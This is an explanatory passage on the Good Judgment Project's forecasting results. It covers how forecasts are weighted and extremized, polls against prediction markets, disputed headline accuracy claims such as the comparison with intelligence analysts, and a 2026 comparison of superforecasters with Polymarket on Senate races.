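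The 2014 paper doesn't give an overall percentage, but its tables show that teams' percentage advantage grew over the life of a question. Averaged over the training groups, team members' Brier scores were about 10% lower than those of people working alone in the first week of a question, 17% to 20% lower in the middle weeks, and 27% to 36% lower in the last week. The percentage rose partly because teams' lead in Brier scores grew from 0.04 or 0.05 to 0.08 or 0.09, and partly because everyone's scores were lower by then. Both 10% and 23% fall within this range, but neither means that teams were right that much more often. In the data of Moore and colleagues, untrained people in teams picked the right outcome 62.9% of the time, compared with 60.7% for untrained people working alone.

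## Combining forecasts, and how large the advantage was

The Good Judgment Project used an algorithm to combine hundreds of separate forecasts into one probability per question. Tetlock and his colleagues credited the algorithm with the largest of their four gains. It also makes some of the project's most famous claims harder to interpret, because they compare the algorithm's output with forecasts made without one.

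### How the algorithm worked

According to the 2014 paper by Mellers, Murray and colleagues, the best algorithm gave some forecasters more weight than others, discounted old forecasts, and "extremized" the combined forecast by pushing it closer to 0% or 100%.

Suppose four people have forecast whether a ceasefire will last until the end of the year. One gave a forecast of 20% two months ago and has not updated it since. This week, an excellent forecaster who updates often said 80%, a good one said 65% and an average one said 50%. The plain average of all four is 54%.

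The algorithm first discounts old forecasts, and in this example it drops the 20% altogether. It then weights the others, giving more weight to people with good records who updated often, which is why AI Impacts calls it "elitist". If the weights are 3, 2 and 1, the average is (3 × 80 + 2 × 65 + 50) / 6, or 70%.

The last step replaces the average p with p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a), where a is a number chosen in advance. This raises the odds to the power a. With a = 2, an average of 70% (odds of 7 to 3) becomes about 84.5% (odds of 49 to 9).

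*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) takes the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds instead of averaging their probabilities. In this example that gives 71% before extremizing, so the choice makes little difference.

### Why averages are too timid

Extremizing makes a forecast more confident without adding any evidence. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) justify it in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* with the example of a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone picks a coin at random, flips it and gets heads. Heads is twice as likely from the two-headed coin, so the chance that the coin is two-headed is 2/3.

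Suppose two forecasters each see a different flip of the same coin, and both flips are heads. Each forecaster gives a probability of 2/3 that the coin is two-headed, so their average is also 2/3. But two heads in a row are four times as likely from a two-headed coin as from a fair one, so the right answer is 4/5. With ten forecasters and ten heads, the odds would be 1,024 to 1, but the average would still be 2/3.

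In this example, the correct value of a is the number of separate flips. If everyone saw the same flip, a should be 1, which leaves the average unchanged. Everybody says 2/3 in both situations, so whoever runs the algorithm can't tell them apart from the forecasts alone and has to judge how much evidence the forecasters share.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) identifies a second cause. Near the ends of the scale, random errors mostly push forecasts towards the middle. If the right forecast is 97%, a careless person can be at most three points too high but could easily be 30 points too low, and such errors pull the mean towards 50%. Taking the median avoids this problem, but not the problem of scattered evidence.

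Superforecasters shared what they knew, so the average of their forecasts needed little or no extremizing. At the Edge class in 2015, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman asked whether they would do better if they worked alone and an algorithm then extremized their forecasts. Tetlock replied that there was little to gain from extremizing even when combining forecasts from several superforecaster teams, which had little contact with one another. Mellers added that the teams' members started with far more knowledge to share. Kahneman's question remains open because the project never had superforecasters work in isolation.

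### How far to push

The table shows how different values of *a* change an average forecast of 70%. A forecast of 84.5% scores better than one of 70% if the event happens and worse if it doesn't. According to the forum post *Aggregating forecasts*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues estimated that the best value of *a* for their data was between 1.161 and 3.921.

| Value of a | Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Pays if such events happen more than |
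|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 70% | 0.18 | 0.98 | – |
| 1.161 | 73% | 0.15 | 1.06 | 71% of the time |
| 2 | 84.5% | 0.05 | 1.43 | 77% of the time |
| 3.921 | 97% | 0.002 | 1.86 | 83% of the time |

Under the Brier score, the forecast closer to the true frequency does better on average, so the break-even point is always halfway between the old forecast and the new one. With a = 2, extremizing the crowd's 70% forecasts helps only if those events happen more than about 77% of the time.

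The project estimated the size of the push from earlier data, which works as long as new questions and forecasters resemble the old ones. The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* expresses caution about the method because it adds a number that somebody has to choose.

The formula also pushes forecasts away from 50%, which isn't always the right starting point. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* argues for pushing away from the base rate instead. In one set of second-season questions, 23 of the 123 events happened, or 19%. If two people start from that rate and separate evidence leads each of them to 30%, both have found reasons to think the event more likely than usual, and the correct combined forecast is about 44%. The standard formula with a = 2 would lower their 30% to 16%. On several public data sets, the paper's method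 made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases.

### Polls against markets

A prediction market combines forecasts without an algorithm, because traders who disagree with the price can bet against it. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, a study by Atanasov, Tetlock and others, compared markets with prediction polls, in which people state probabilities. The project randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to markets or polls and had them forecast 261 events over two seasons.

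Market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the polls in both seasons. But when the researchers discounted old forecasts, weighted people by their records and recalibrated the result, team polls beat the markets. Their advantage was largest early in long-running questions. "According to the theory, prediction markets should 'always win'," Tetlock said in Penn Almanac's *Prediction polls more accurate than prediction markets*.

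This may explain some conflicting figures. *Superforecasting*, as quoted by AI Impacts, says that markets beat ordinary teams by about 20% and that superforecaster teams beat markets by 15% to 30%. Elsewhere Tetlock has called ordinary teams and markets about equal. Both claims could be right if one comparison used plain averages and the other used processed forecasts, but the quoted passage doesn't specify which it used.

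In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) found that combining market prices with people's stated beliefs was significantly more accurate than using prices alone. The prices evidently did not reflect everything the traders knew.

The tournament's markets differed from financial markets because the project couldn't pay anyone for accuracy. Tetlock acknowledged in 2015 that the project had not shown superforecasters could regularly beat large markets with plenty of real money in them.

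### The superforecasters without the algorithm

*The First Championship Season*, a company page copied on Longterm Wiki, says that the plain median of the superforecasters' forecasts was "virtually indistinguishable" from the project's best algorithm. That algorithm used the superforecasters' forecasts and those of 1,200 other people. The comparison therefore shows that the other 1,200 added little, but not how well the algorithm would have done without the superforecasters. Tetlock partly answered that question at the Edge class, where he said that extremizing often made the forecasts of the mass of volunteers almost as good as the superforecasters'.

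Formulas more complex than a plain average can still help elite forecasters a little. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar tested theirs on 44 superforecasters in the second season. It lowered the Brier score from 0.264 for the plain average to 0.246 (both doubled to match the scale used here). That is a 7% improvement, compared with 35% for the project's algorithm on its forecasters in general.

### Dividing up the credit

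In 2015 Tetlock gave a different breakdown of the project's gains from the one he had published with colleagues a year earlier.

| Cause | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Talent | 10% | 40% |
| Teams | 10% | 10% |
| Training | 10% | 10% |
| Algorithms | 35% | 25% or more |

The figure for talent probably rose so much because the meaning of "talent" changed. The 2014 figure leaves out the elite teams, and 40% makes more sense if it includes the superforecasters.

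The 2015 figures total at least 85%, so they look like shares of a whole. If each is instead a reduction in the error left by the previous step, improvements of 40%, 10%, 10% and 25% leave 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.75 of the original error, or about 36%, a total improvement of about 64%. That is close to the 60% by which Tetlock and colleagues say the project's best algorithms beat the average of its control group.

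The match may be a coincidence, because even multiplying assumes that each method works equally well regardless of which others are used. The algorithm helped ordinary volunteers a lot but superforecasters only a little, so it gets much more of the credit if its effect is counted before that of the superforecasters. Dividing the credit fairly would require results for every combination of methods, which the published breakdowns don't provide.

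Neither list includes management, even though Tetlock blamed the rivals' failure on their management and praised his own project manager in the same Edge class.

### The headline claims

Good Judgment's three best-known figures compare different things.

| Claim | Whose forecasts | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 35% to 72% more accurate than rival teams | The superforecasters' median | The other research teams in the tournament |
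| Over 50% more accurate than the control group | The project's best combined forecasts | The plain average of untrained people working alone |
| Over 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts | An algorithm's combination of ordinary forecasters and superforecasters | The price in a prediction market for analysts |

The range for the rival teams comes from the company. Tetlock and colleagues put the lead of the project's best algorithms over other teams at 40%, and *Superforecasting* gives 30% to 70%, so the lead was clearly large. The top of the range may partly reflect a weak opponent. If "72% more accurate" means a Brier score 72% lower, that opponent did better than someone who answered 50% to every two-outcome question only if the superforecasters scored below 0.14.

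The control-group figure has the best support. In a statement on the company's website, Steven Rieber, a programme manager at IARPA, called it the largest improvement in human forecasting in the published research. *Superforecasting* puts the lead at 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Because the project assigned people to the control group at random, better recruitment can't explain the gap. But the figure compares the combined effect of all the project's methods with that of almost no intervention, and a plain average of forecasts, some of them out of date, is easy to improve on.

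These percentages are also easy to misread. Cutting a Brier score from 0.40 to 0.16 is a 60% improvement, but on a two-outcome question it means giving the eventual outcome a 72% chance instead of 55%. Tetlock and colleagues report that the best algorithms gave the eventual outcome more than a 50% chance in 86.2% of daily forecasts.

### Did they beat the intelligence analysts?

The claim about analysts first appeared in David Ignatius's *Washington Post* column on 1 November 2013. Citing a participant in the project, Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepts and other secret material. A later study by IARPA's Seth Goldstein and colleagues found that, on 139 questions from the third season, Good Judgment's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, where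 analysts traded with points instead of money. In a 2017 article, Mellers and others cited that study as showing that superforecasters had beaten the analysts by roughly 30%.

The study had not tested superforecasters separately. In March 2022 the research consultancy Arb published a critique, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022). The winning method, "All Surveys Logit", took recent forecasts from both ordinary volunteers and superforecasters, weighted them by past accuracy, expertise and psychological profile, and extremized the result. The analysts' forecasts were represented only by a market price, apparently based on little trading.

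Two other results in the study suggest that the algorithm accounted for much of the gap. The project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and the plain average of its forecasters did notably worse. Tetlock had noticed something similar, and told the Edge class that the reported lead over the analysts was about the same as the superforecasters' lead over the project's own market. If polls with a good algorithm usually beat small markets by that much, the analysts may have been just as good at forecasting but had a worse way of combining their views.

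Goldstein and colleagues also picked the winning method from about 20 candidates after seeing the results, which tends to make the winner look better than it is. They replied that several other methods came within 2% of it, so this objection is minor.

Other explanations are possible. A commenter on the critique, tim oliver, pointed out that Good Judgment's forecasters received $150 gift cards and that analysts may put too much trust in information because it is secret. Another commenter noted that analysts tend to be specialists, and that nobody outside knows whether they were trading on their own subjects. The market may also be a poor guide to analysts' normal work. An earlier study found the market more accurate than written intelligence reports, but five analysts first had to translate the reports' wording into probabilities. Mandel (2019) replied in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence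 community prediction market is more accurate* that the study's conclusion was premature.

Good Judgment conceded the main point in a forum post. Its executives Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler wrote that the company had no data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts, and admitted that imprecise language on its website had added to the confusion. They could not say where Ignatius's figure came from, since fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when his column appeared.

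They offered an indirect comparison. In the fourth season the superforecasters had their own prediction market, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of All Surveys Logit. If All Surveys Logit beat the analysts' market by 34.7%, then the superforecasters' market should beat the analysts' market too. This is a reasonable reply to the complaint about comparing a poll with a market, but it combines results from different years and different questions, and failing to find a significant difference doesn't prove that two methods are equal.

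The study's results are still impressive. Volunteers without access to classified information roughly matched professional analysts when both groups used markets, and beat them by about a third when the volunteers had a better algorithm. The company has only partly updated its wording to match. A March 2026 copy of its website, Longterm Wiki's *The Superforecasters Track Record*, credits the 30% to "Good Judgment" but lists it under a heading that says superforecasters have beaten all head-to-head competitors.

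### The competition in 2026

According to the same page, 100 superforecasters beat systems combining machine learning with forecasts from more than 1,000 people. AI systems have since become much better at forecasting. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) tested language models on 464 questions from the public forecasting site Metaculus. The best models appeared to beat the site's human crowd but were still well behind a group of expert forecasters. Lu notes that a year earlier, models had struggled to come close to the crowd. Because progress has been so fast, a result from July 2025 is a poor guide to how AI forecasters compare with experts in late 2026.

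Good Judgment has continued to compare its forecasters with markets. On 4 November 2026, the day after the US midterm elections, it published *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (Good Judgment, 2026). People bet real money on Polymarket, a prediction market, so this comparison is closer to the test that Tetlock said in 2015 the project had not attempted. The company scored forecasts that both sides made for 16 races, as they stood the day before the vote. Alaska was still undecided, so it gave two sets of results. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101 if Mary Peltola won there, or 0.108 and 0.130 if Dan Sullivan did. The individual forecasts show that these scores use a scale from 0 to 1, so they must be doubled for comparison with the others given here.

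The superforecasters won either way, but 16 races are a small sample, and the results were probably not independent. In Iowa, Kansas, Ohio, Michigan and South Carolina, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a better chance than Polymarket did, and all five Democrats won. A single national swing that the polls had missed could have produced most of the lead. The favourites differed only in Iowa, where the superforecasters gave Josh Turek a 52% chance and Polymarket gave him 43%. If Turek had lost and Peltola had won, the superforecasters' overall lead would have shrunk by about three-quarters.
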